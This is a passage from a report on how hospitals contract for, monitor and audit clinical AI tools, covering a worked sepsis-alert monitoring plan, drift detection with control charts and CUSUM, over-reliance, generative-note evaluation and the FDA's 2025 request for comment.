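If a contract only requires the vendor to notify the hospital of "material changes", the vendor decides what is material. A better clause sets a number of days' notice, requires a new version number, and covers components the vendor buys from others. A clause limited to the vendor's own code would not cover a change of language model like the one that raised Hyperscribe's scores. The notice should go to whoever monitors the tool, so they can run an extra check before or soon after the change.

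For a sepsis alert, the hospital needs every patient's score, including the scores of patients the alert did not flag, with the time and version for each. With data on flagged patients alone, it can calculate positive predictive value but not sensitivity. For a generative tool, the hospital needs a record of how each output was produced. Hyperscribe can log the prompts, responses, timing and model settings at each step, but only if audit logging is switched on, so the contract should state who switches it on and who may read the logs. For data exported from the hospital to the vendor, the guidance recommends listing the permitted uses. It also suggests that hospitals consider including rights over the tool's outputs and over local performance data. Hospitals that want to pool their results especially need the rights over performance data.

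The audit rights in the guidance cover only the data use agreement. A hospital can check whether a vendor complies with it and impose penalties if the vendor does not. A hospital that wants to inspect validation records or the history of changes has to negotiate for this separately. A Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, illustrates what such checks can find. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The pilot concerns payment rather than care, but a hospital can make the same comparison if it keeps both the AI's output and the final decision.

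The guidance recommends that hospitals have a channel for telling the vendor about local problems. The vendor should also have to tell the hospital, within a fixed number of days, about serious faults that other customers have found, because a vendor with hundreds of customers will often learn of a fault long before any single hospital could detect it.

Small hospitals have little power to change a large vendor's standard contract. They could negotiate together, or at least refuse to pay for an update until they have its version number and test results.

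### A plan for the invented sepsis alert

A monitoring plan turns test results into duties. Each line needs a measure, a baseline, a trigger threshold, a named person, a deadline and an action. If a threshold has no named person, staff who see the alert on a dashboard tend to assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, also want hospitals to settle roles and escalation routes in advance. In their scheme, technical staff measure differences between patient groups, and a clinical governance body decides what to do about them. They built the scheme from published literature and have not tested it, but the division makes sense. A data scientist can measure how many cases an alert misses but is not the right person to decide how many misses the hospital should tolerate.

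The invented alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it misses 200 of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis cases a year. Under the plan below, the hospital reviews the alert if sensitivity falls below 75% (more than 250 missed cases a year) and switches it off at 65% (350 missed cases). All the entries in the table are invented, and a real plan would list named people and their deputies instead of job titles.

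| Measure | Baseline | Trigger threshold | Person | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, every quarter | 80% | Below 75% | Clinical owner | 10 working days | Review missed cases, inputs and version; report to the committee |
| Sensitivity, every quarter | 80% | 65% or lower | Chief medical officer | Same day | Switch off the alert and start the agreed substitute |
| Positive predictive value, every month | 30% | Below 22% | Lead nurse | 10 working days | Review false alarms and the alert setting |
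| Patients without a usable score, every day | 2% | Above 10% | IT manager on duty | 4 hours | Tell the wards; repair the data feed |
| Version number, every day | The version tested | Any unannounced change | Data scientist | Next working day | Contact the developer; repeat the local test |

The threshold of 22% corresponds roughly to a fall in specificity from 90% to 85%, which would raise the number of alerts from about 52 to 70 a week. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice on the ward. If sensitivity fell to 65%, the hospital would get 49 alerts a week instead of 52, and positive predictive value would drop only from 30% to 25%. The quarterly count of missed cases is therefore worth the extra work.

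Switching off at 65% needs more justification than it first seems to, because the alert would still flag 650 patients with sepsis a year. It is the right decision only if patients would do better without the alert. Suppose that staff recognised 70% of cases in time before the hospital had it. Suppose also that they now treat every flagged patient in time, but rely on the alert so much that they recognise only 10% of the cases it misses. If *s* is the alert's sensitivity, the share of cases they catch is

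*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)

When the system's sensitivity is 80%, they catch 82% of cases. At 65%, they catch 68.5%, slightly fewer than they caught on their own. The break-even point is about 67%, so 65% is a reasonable threshold for switching the system off.

But if staff have remained watchful and still recognise half the cases that the alert misses, staff and the alert together would catch 82.5% of all cases even at an alert sensitivity of 65%, and the hospital should leave the alert on while it looks for the fault. To set this threshold, a hospital needs to know how well its staff recognise sepsis without help. It can measure that during a silent trial, but it has far fewer chances once the alert is live.

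The effort should match the risk, so a hospital may not need five lines for a scheduling tool. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for tools that only help with administration or documentation.

### False alarms and box-ticking

One objection to fixed thresholds is that chance alone can trigger a review. The invented hospital has about 83 sepsis cases a month. Even if nothing had changed, measured sensitivity would fall below 75% in about one month in seven, and a hospital that checked monthly would start at least one needless review in about five years out of six. After a few needless reviews, people would stop taking them seriously, much as nurses stop responding to an alert that is usually wrong.

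Quarterly checks use about 250 cases, so chance alone would trigger a review in only about one year in ten, but they take longer to detect a real decline. If sensitivity dropped to 65% at the start of a quarter, the alert would miss about 38 more patients than usual before the figures were in. The plan therefore also includes daily checks on missing scores and version numbers, which don't depend on counting sepsis cases. Statistical methods that follow results continuously can further improve the trade-off between false alarms and delay. A hospital with 4,000 admissions a year would see only 50 cases a quarter, giving a margin of error of 11 points either way, so it would do better to use annual or pooled figures.

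Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A team that has to keep sensitivity above 75% can do so by making the alert fire more readily, which produces more false alarms. The plan discourages this by also measuring positive predictive value. A team may also treat a sensitivity of 76% as permission to do nothing, even if it was 80% and then 78% in the previous quarters. The plan should state that the named person must act at the threshold, and that anyone may ask for a review sooner.

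Without a threshold, the people who chose the tool usually decide whether to act on poor results, and they have reasons to explain a bad quarter away. They may be right about one bad quarter, but by the third they should have to persuade someone else. This is a good reason to set thresholds before go-live, though it rests more on reasoning than on trials. The literature contains no agreed values, so a hospital should expect to revise its first thresholds and should record its reasons.

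### Hyperscribe: a worked loop for generated notes

A monitoring plan for AI-drafted notes can't use sensitivity, so the developer or the hospital first has to construct another measure. Shah and colleagues did this for Hyperscribe and connected the measure to user complaints and the release of new versions.

The researchers started with 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric for a good note. A second clinician did the same independently. A language model then marked the drafts against each rubric in three rounds. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest score. Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and the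 researchers selected 1,646 that passed, two for each case.

Each new version of Hyperscribe drafts ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. Before releasing the version, the developer compares its notes' scores with those of earlier versions. Seven versions produced about 57,000 notes in total.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
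| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Clinicians who used Hyperscribe with their own patients sent 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the team linked each one to an investigation record. The most common complaints, made in 39% of comments, were about faulty or missing chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. In eight comments, clinicians reported that the software had attributed statements to the wrong speaker. Because Hyperscribe logs each step separately, the engineers could trace this error to one prompt. They rewrote the prompt and changed the speech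 recognition provider, after which only two more such comments followed. Another fifth of the comments were about the controls, such as a recording that users could not stop while it was paused. Scoring with the rubrics could not have revealed that problem, because they cover only the text.

As error reports became less common over the three months, positive comments rose from 14% to 45% of the feedback.

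The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, including training and rubrics the researchers did not select. Computing cost about $25,000, or roughly $3,600 for each version. At the study's estimate of about $29.50 per clinician-written rubric, the clinicians' time would come to around $92,000. Once the rubrics exist, testing another version is cheap, but few hospitals could afford to write them for one product. A developer can spread the cost over all its customers, and a hospital can then ask for the results under its contract.

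The study shows that the parts of such a loop can work together, but it is weaker evidence that the loop caused the improvement. Canvas Medical paid for the clinicians' work, and several of its staff took part in the study. The study had no control group of practices using an unchanged version of the software, so the share of error reports may have fallen because users learned how to work with it, or because the least satisfied users stopped commenting. Shah and colleagues reply that feedback kept coming in, which makes the second explanation less likely but not the first.

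Nearly all the gain in the median also coincided with the new foundation models in version 5. The test was more useful for showing that a change did no harm, as when version 6 cut running costs by 20% to 30% with no loss of quality on these cases. The researchers may have made the test easier by keeping only rubrics that let the language model tell a good draft from a bad one. Clinicians said treatment plans were especially hard to turn into criteria, so the test may under-represent errors in them.

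A hospital adapting this method should not base its threshold on the median. A quarter of the notes from version 7 scored 80% or less, and those notes are more likely than a typical one to harm patients. For some faults, the threshold should be a single case. Shah and colleagues give "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as one example of an issue that needs longer investigation. One confirmed report that details from one patient have entered another's record should be enough to restrict the tool, however high its average score.

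## Monitoring performance in use

The thresholds in a monitoring plan help only if the hospital can measure the quantities they apply to, which is difficult for most clinical AI. A hospital can learn within minutes that a sepsis alert has stopped running, but it may need months to learn that the alert has begun to miss more patients, and it may never know for certain how many lives the alert saves.

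### What to watch

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Stanford Health Care divides its monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity is the model's ability to find its input data and deliver its output to the right place without delay. *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025) points out that this matters whatever the model predicts. Performance is whether the output stays accurate as patients and practice change, and impact is whether clinicians and patients still benefit. Hospitals should also track how clinicians respond to the output and how results differ between groups of patients, because either can go wrong while the overall figures look normal.

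| What to watch | Example for a sepsis alert | When the figure arrives | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and uptime | Share of patients without a usable score | Minutes to a day | A system can run smoothly and be wrong |
| Model performance | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration | Weeks to months | Missed cases are hard to find, and treatment changes outcomes |
| Clinicians' responses | Share of alerts that staff dismiss; tests they order afterwards | Hours to days | Staff may dismiss an alert because they already know about the patient |
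| Patient outcomes | Time to antibiotics; deaths from sepsis | Days to months | Staffing, other treatments and the season also affect outcomes |
| Differences between groups | Sensitivity by sex, age and ethnic group | Months to years | Small numbers |

Monitoring depends on a record of each time the model ran. Patient-record software logs who opened which chart, but not the use of AI models. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog. Each record includes the model version, user, patient, inputs and outputs. Staff or software can add the outcome and any feedback later. The researchers tried MedLog on four systems in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, and collected between 3,406 and 2.9 million records per system.

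### Inputs and uptime at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic uses 17 radiology algorithms built by its own staff, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors them, which it has done in earnest since spring 2024. Daily automatic emails warn IT staff of crashes and high memory use. Every week the clinic checks the number of runs against limits based on earlier years, and compares scanner settings and patient characteristics with those in the development data. Once a year it reviews each algorithm with its users.

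The weekly count of runs is the simplest of these checks, and it found two complete failures. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped running because somebody had changed the text label on a series of MRI images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Another, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped after the technical architecture changed. The clinic already had an alternative model, so the team retired the old one. An accuracy test would have found neither fault, since there was no output to test. Before 2024, radiologists often discovered missing results themselves, which delayed their reports.

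A third fault took longer to understand because each error report seemed to involve a different problem. An algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain failed more and more often during 2024. When the team pooled the failures for the annual review, it found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners and were caused by the large images and thin slices these scanners often produce. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish an outline that the algorithm had started and 44 minutes to draw one from scratch, while the algorithm often ran for more than an hour on the oversized images before it failed. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model.

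Even counting use is difficult. The software processes images automatically, so the number of runs includes results that nobody looked at. Radiologists can also read a result without clicking anything, so the number of results they formally accept misses some use. One sudden rise in recorded use came from a single new user who was handling the results of the wrong algorithm. These figures are also little help in judging whether the outlines are correct. For that, Mayo relies mainly on staff who review, correct or report them.

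### Three kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the data that enter the model. Examples include Mayo's new scanners and the switch in image file format that disabled the kidney model in Toronto.

Drift can also be a change in how common the condition is. Suppose the hospital with the hypothetical sepsis alert opens a cancer ward, and the share of admissions with sepsis rises from 5% to 8%. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, positive predictive value rises from 30% to 41%. Missed cases also rise, from 200 to 320 a year, even though the higher predictive value makes the alert seem to have improved.

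The most troublesome kind of drift is a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, so that the same data come to predict something different. BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care in Bern, shows how this could happen. Noori and colleagues logged it for 114 days in 212 patients. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when their last test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried. If the unit began to test everyone on a fixed schedule, a recent test would no longer indicate a worried doctor, and the model's predictions would go wrong even though every input looked normal.

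BEACON had depended on recent tests from the start, so this dependence was not drift. Its developers had looked for the problem and found only a minor effect, but their test excluded the periods when measurements were missing. In live use, a clinician could easily take a falling score as good news when it only reflected an old blood test.

Real events often combine several kinds of drift. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues studied an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, using data from 791,319 patients over eight months. During heat waves, floods and winter storms, the rate of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points from a baseline of 18.8%. The AUROC, 0.646 on ordinary days, fell by up to 0.084. A higher rate of missed appointments doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, so the link between the model's inputs and attendance had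 probably changed too, because people were staying at home for reasons that had little to do with their past attendance.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes that hospitals treat each check for drift as a formal statistical test that compares data from before and after deployment. Tests on inputs are quick because they do not need outcomes, but they cannot show whether a change matters. With thousands of patients, even a trivial difference in average age will be statistically significant. Kore and colleagues (2024), whose work is among the 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, found clinically meaningful drift in the data without an obvious fall in overall performance. An alarm about inputs is a good reason to check the model's accuracy before deciding whether to switch it off.

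The choice of performance measure also matters, because Chi and colleagues (2022) found in the same review that calibration could worsen while discrimination held fairly steady. For example, if a new treatment halved every patient's risk of death, calibration would worsen, but a hospital that tracked only discrimination, using the AUROC, would not notice.

### How soon a fall in sensitivity shows

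Suppose the invented alert's sensitivity suddenly falls from 80% to 70%, so that it misses about eight more of the hospital's roughly 83 monthly sepsis cases.

The simplest way to look for this is a control chart. The hospital plots each month's sensitivity and investigates any month that falls below a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations below the baseline. The standard deviation of a monthly figure is

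√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 83) ≈ 4.4 percentage points,

so the limit is about 67%. When true sensitivity is 70%, chance takes the monthly figure below 67% only about one month in four, and the chart needs nearly 4 months on average to show the problem.

The chart is slow because it judges every month on its own. Three months at 71%, 69% and 70% are together strong evidence of a decline, but none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from one case to the next. The hospital starts with a score S of zero and updates it after each sepsis case:

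S = max(0, S + w)

The weight w is +0.405 if the alert missed the case and −0.134 if it caught it. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at 70% sensitivity divided by its probability at 80% sensitivity. The probability of a miss is 30% at the lower sensitivity and 20% at the higher, so its weight is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.405. The weight for a catch is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134. At 80% sensitivity, five typical cases contain one miss and four catches, which together lower S by about 0.13, so S tends to stay close to zero. At 70%, ten typical cases raise S by about 0.28. The hospital investigates when S reaches a chosen limit.

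| Method | Average time to detect a fall to 70% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart, three-sigma limit | Nearly 4 months | Several decades |
| Cumulative sum, limit 4 | 1.3 months | About 2 years |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | 1.7 months | About 5½ years |

With a limit of 4, the hospital would detect the fall after about 11 additional missed patients, compared with about 32 for the chart. It would also get a false alarm about every two years, which seems acceptable if an alarm only leads to a review by the person named in the monitoring plan.

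However, this comparison overstates the advantage of the cumulative sum, because much of the chart's slowness comes from a limit set so low that it almost never produces a false alarm. If the hospital raised the limit to about 72% and accepted a false alarm about every two years, the chart would detect the fall in about a month and a half. The cumulative sum would still be somewhat faster, and it can raise an alarm mid-month. But a hospital without a statistician could get most of the benefit from an ordinary chart with a tighter limit.

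These figures are approximations that assume cases are independent, the fall is sudden and staff classify each case correctly and immediately. If reviewers need six weeks to confirm who had sepsis, the hospital has to add six weeks to every detection time.

The AUROC would be a worse choice for this purpose because, as *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) notes, it is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change. The paper also raises another possible aim for monitoring, which is to keep patients' exposure to a faulty model as short as possible. This may call for different measures from those that best estimate the size of a decline.

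### Why true performance is hard to see

#### Outcomes arrive late

A model's accuracy cannot be checked until the outcomes it predicts are known, which usually takes days for sepsis but six months for a score that predicts death within six months. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a live model that predicts whether a cancer patient will need the emergency department within 30 days. While waiting for the outcomes, its developers tracked data quality and the pattern of its predictions, which they call leading indicators. These show early that something has changed, but not whether the predictions have become less accurate.

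Another approach is to estimate how reliable each prediction is at the moment the model makes it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes an "Ensemble Monitoring Model" for software that detects bleeding in the brain. A group of other models assesses the same scan, and the radiologist gets a warning when confidence in the result is low. The hospital has to run and maintain the extra models. They may also have the same weaknesses as the original model, in which case they will all give the same wrong answer.

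#### Few people check the unflagged patients

Staff have little reason to look for sepsis in patients whom the alert did not flag. The invented hospital has 17,300 such patients a year, and 200 of them have sepsis. A doctor who reviewed the charts of 300 of the 17,300, chosen at random, would expect to find only three or four cases, far too few to estimate the alert's sensitivity.

The hospital can do better by searching all its records for signs of sepsis, such as positive blood cultures combined with several days of antibiotics, and then reviewing the patients it finds. This makes the work manageable, but the search will miss patients whom nobody tested. If the alert and the staff both missed a patient, the record may contain no sign of sepsis, and measured sensitivity will be too high.

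#### A useful alert changes the outcome it predicts

If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20% of the 800 patients whom the hypothetical alert correctly flags each year, the hospital's figures will count those 160 patients' alerts as false alarms because the patients never develop sepsis.

| Per year (invented) | Without any effect of treatment | Treatment averts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis recorded | 800 | 640 |
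| Flagged, no sepsis recorded | 1,900 | 2,060 |
| Not flagged, sepsis recorded | 200 | 200 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 76% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 30% | 24% |

Measured sensitivity and positive predictive value can both fall because an alert has become more useful, as treatment prevents some of the cases it flagged. If treatment averted 30% of those cases, measured sensitivity would fall to 74% and positive predictive value to 21%. Both would cross the thresholds for review in the hospital's monitoring plan.

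*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a model's success can make it look inaccurate. In its example, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

Alarms can also make measured performance look too high by prompting more tests. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a BEACON alarm for circulatory failure and 60% at randomly chosen other times. More tests find more abnormal results, some of which then confirm the alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests, because doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether its measured figures are too low or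 too high without knowing how staff respond to alarms.

#### The remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the alert from a random group of patients and measure sensitivity among them. If the invented hospital silenced the alert for 10% of admissions, 80 patients a year with sepsis would go without an alert they should have had. If treatment averts a fifth of cases, 16 of them would develop sepsis that the hospital could have prevented. The group would include 100 sepsis cases a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points either way. Once there is good evidence that an alert helps, the harm of withholding it outweighs the value of this measurement. Withholding is much easier to justify while the benefit is unknown, and it then also provides a randomised trial of the alert.

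An easier option is to look only at patients who did not receive the early treatment. These patients aren't typical, since doctors tend to treat those who look most ill. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) therefore suggests monitoring how often the outcome occurs among untreated patients with similar characteristics and predicted risks. This gives valid results if the recorded data include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, or if the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. A hospital can't fully verify either condition. The method also needs enough untreated high-risk patients, who become rarer as clinicians trust the alert more.

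Hospitals can also measure what the alert is supposed to change, such as the time from first signs to antibiotics. This figure is quick to obtain and treatment does not distort it, but it does not measure whether the right patients are getting antibiotics faster. Hospitals can keep two baselines as well, one from the silent trial and one from the first few months of live use. A fall in measured sensitivity when the alert goes live may well be an effect of treatment, while a fall two years later, with no change in how staff respond, is more likely to be a real decline.

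A hospital should avoid correcting the model automatically whenever its performance figures fall. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, retraining a model on outcomes that its own alerts have altered may remove signals that made it useful. A model retrained on the hypothetical hospital's data would learn that 160 patients with all the signs of early sepsis had turned out to be fine.

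### Overrides and over-reliance

A hospital can easily count how often clinicians dismiss an alert or change a draft, but the count is hard to interpret. Noori and colleagues followed a model in Ho Chi Minh City that uses wearable sensor data to predict whether tetanus will get worse. Clinicians ignored more alerts in the patients with the most severe disease, even though they more often judged those alerts to be correct. The staff may have been tired of alerts, or they may already have known how ill these patients were. The study had only 15 patients, too few to settle which explanation is right, but it shows that a high dismissal rate does not always mean that the alerts are bad.

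A very low dismissal rate can be more worrying than a high one. Suppose a hospital knows from independent checks that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and that clinicians agree with it in 99%. Because they disagree with at most 1% of its outputs, they must have accepted at least four in five of its errors. Agreement above the tool's accuracy is a direct sign of over-reliance, and the hospital can calculate it from figures it should already have.

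*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a platform for monitoring radiology AI at two NHS sites, in a simulated clinical environment. The platform tracks how often human readers and the AI agree over time, as a proxy for automation bias. Patient data stay at each site, but overall results can be compared between sites. The simulation showed that this monitoring is feasible, but not whether it would detect real over-reliance. Agreement may rise because clinicians have stopped checking the AI's output, or because a new version of the AI makes fewer mistakes.

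A hospital can separate these explanations by asking a second clinician to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If the first clinician's errors match the AI's more often than the second clinician's do, the first is probably relying on the AI. Clinicians' time is expensive, so a hospital would reserve this check for tools where a wrong output could do serious harm. Direct evidence of automation bias in routine care is scarce. El Arab and colleagues mention one probable case, which Rohren and colleagues documented in 2025 while monitoring a radiology tool.

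Alarm records can also support staff complaints. Clinicians in Bern had said that BEACON raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at nearly the same rate in patients who later deteriorated and in those who remained stable. Doctors are usually at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped notifying them of alarms during that hour.

### Differences between groups

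An overall figure can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a tenth of the invented hospital's sepsis cases come from one ethnic group, and sensitivity in that group falls from 80% to 50%, overall sensitivity falls only to 77%, which would not cross any threshold in the plan.

Checking each group separately delays detection because each group has fewer cases. For a group with about eight sepsis cases a month, the cumulative sum would take about 13 months to detect a fall to 70%, compared with 1.3 months for the whole hospital. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of groups. If a hospital runs ten separate charts, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm in a year, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that year.

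In the Bern study, BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women than for men (AUROC 0.81 compared with 0.87). Noori and colleagues also measured this gap in successive 18-day periods and applied a cumulative sum to it. In early February 2026, the gap reached 0.31 and the cumulative sum briefly crossed its warning limit. They think the spike probably occurred because each period included few patients. The steady difference over the whole study deserves more attention than the spike, but a cumulative sum designed to find changes is not suited to detecting a gap that was there from the start.

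Gaps in a model's performance between patient groups can also widen over the years. *Emerging algorithmic bias* calls this "fairness drift" and studies it with models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013 and tracked their performance on operations from 2014 to 2023. They also simulated the usual maintenance, in which the developer monitors performance and updates the model for the whole patient population at once. This can restore average accuracy without restoring it for every group, so a hospital should repeat its group comparisons after an update.

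### Generated text

A hospital that uses a drafting tool has to review a sample of the notes, and the sample size determines how likely it is to find serious errors. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 37% for 100 notes and about 5% for 300. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the serious errors they read, the chance of finding none in 300 notes rises to 9%. At five minutes a note, one 300-note review of one tool takes 25 hours of a clinician's time.

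A language model used as a grader can read every note, and it is most useful for deciding which ones clinicians should read. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes a month, 100 of them with serious errors, and the grader flags 500 notes, including 60 of the 100. Clinicians who read the flagged notes will find up to 60 with serious errors, whereas 500 random notes would include about five. The other 40 are among the notes the grader passed, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of those. The hospital should also rerun the grader regularly on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have marked, because an update to the grader can change its scores for the same notes.

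User feedback is the least expensive way to monitor a system and the least complete. Stanford's experience with ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's record, lets us compare feedback with systematic checks. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital offered the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and that 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users. They use it for so many purposes that the team sorted their questions into 849 clusters, which no test set prepared in advance could have fully covered.

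About 30% of the outputs are summaries. The team sampled 10% of the conversations held between 9 September and 1 December 2025, which yielded 719 summaries. It split each summary into individual claims and checked them against the patient's record. Summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). The averages in the July pilot were 0.74 and 1.75, so there was no sign that quality had declined. Typical errors in the pilot were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values, and actions attributed to the wrong person.

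Only about 5% of users gave feedback. Two thirds of it was positive overall, and 73% for summaries of a patient's history. Yet half of the sampled summaries contained two or more unsupported claims. Many of these errors may have been too small to bother anyone, since a slightly wrong date counts the same as a wrong diagnosis. Users also probably missed some, because people ask for a summary when they have not read the whole record. A hospital that relied on feedback alone would have a much more favourable picture of the tool.

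Stanford can monitor fixed tasks more closely. Its seven "automations" each apply the same instructions to many patients, for example to find people who might benefit from hospice care. Each automation has a test set with clinician-checked answers, which the team reruns whenever the underlying language model changes. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' data to check whether the hospital's systems still deliver the same information. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on. This figure resembles positive predictive value and likewise does not measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. Of the patients clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care, which gives some idea of the tool's practical effect.

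Another inexpensive check is to ask a model the same question several times. At UC San Diego Health, a language model answers questions about patients' records for mandatory reports on sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers agreed 95% of the time on average. Agreement was 99% on whether a patient had refused treatment but only 86% on whether there was an infection, which requires more interpretation of the notes. A hospital can use disagreement to decide what a person should review, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

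### The FDA's request for comment

The FDA invited comments on 30 September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that developers evaluate many devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift, and adds that users' behaviour and new clinical guidelines can affect results.

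The questions fall into six groups:

- which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability people use, and over what period
- which tools they use to monitor devices, and how they divide the work between human experts and automatic checks
- where the data come from, and how to deal with gaps and poor quality
- what triggers a closer evaluation, and how people define and respond to a decline in performance
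- how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time
- what obstacles and incentives they have met, and how they protect patients' privacy

The FDA was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale, with evidence from real care. The programmes at Mayo and Stanford would qualify, but they mostly cover tools that one well-staffed institution built or assembled for itself. The agency did not ask directly how a hospital could monitor a vendor's device when the vendor controls the version and the logs, although answers to its questions about data sources and obstacles could cover this.

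Comments on the FDA document closed on 1 December 2025. The document was neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA said it proposed no policy change, so it created no duty to monitor and set no acceptable rate of performance decline. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI again addressed monitoring as a set of questions.

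## Audits of systems and certification of hospitals

An audit is a planned, documented examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Monitoring covers only what somebody decided to measure, so a hospital that tracks only the overall accuracy of an X-ray tool will not learn that the tool fails in patients with deformed bones. An audit can find such a failure because it gives auditors time to read individual errors and look for what they have in common. Monitoring runs continuously, whereas a hospital might audit a tool before launch, after a major update and then once a year.

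*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses the audit of a tool for detecting hip fractures as its example. In testing on 400 X-rays, the tool had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. In the audit, its overall error rate was 2.5%, but it was wrong in half of the cases with abnormal bones or joints, such as those caused by Paget's disease.

### The medical algorithmic audit

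Liu and colleagues adapted their method from one designed for companies to check their own AI development. Their version is for developers, who can change the model, and for hospitals, which can usually change only how staff use it.

The audit starts with scoping, in which the auditors write down the system's intended use and its intended impact, meaning what should improve for patients or the hospital. For the hip fracture tool, the intended impact was a shorter time to admission and surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Two hospitals may buy the same product for different reasons, so the same error may matter much more at one than at the other. The auditors also list any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

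In the mapping step, auditors follow the data from the scanner or laboratory to the system's output, and the patient from arrival to treatment. They then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which they list the ways each step could go wrong. They score each failure by how severe it is, how often it happens and how likely staff are to catch it in time, and combine the scores into a "risk priority number". In the hip fracture audit, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The auditor left out the detection score because staff would have had trouble catching most of the failures.

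Liu and colleagues warn that the number ranks risks but does not measure safety. If auditors multiply the severity and frequency scores, as engineers often do, a fatal failure that happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same number as a trivial one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). A hospital that accepted every risk below 5 would accept both.

The auditors then collect the version number, a description of the training data, a diagram of the data flow and the results of earlier tests. Developers rarely let outsiders see a model's code, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the same benefit by submitting new cases and examining the outputs. They consider the training data itself a low priority, because a model's errors on that data often have little to do with its errors in use. A hospital negotiating a contract should therefore care more about being able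 to submit test cases than about seeing the code.

Testing comes next and is the hardest step to standardise. It has three parts:

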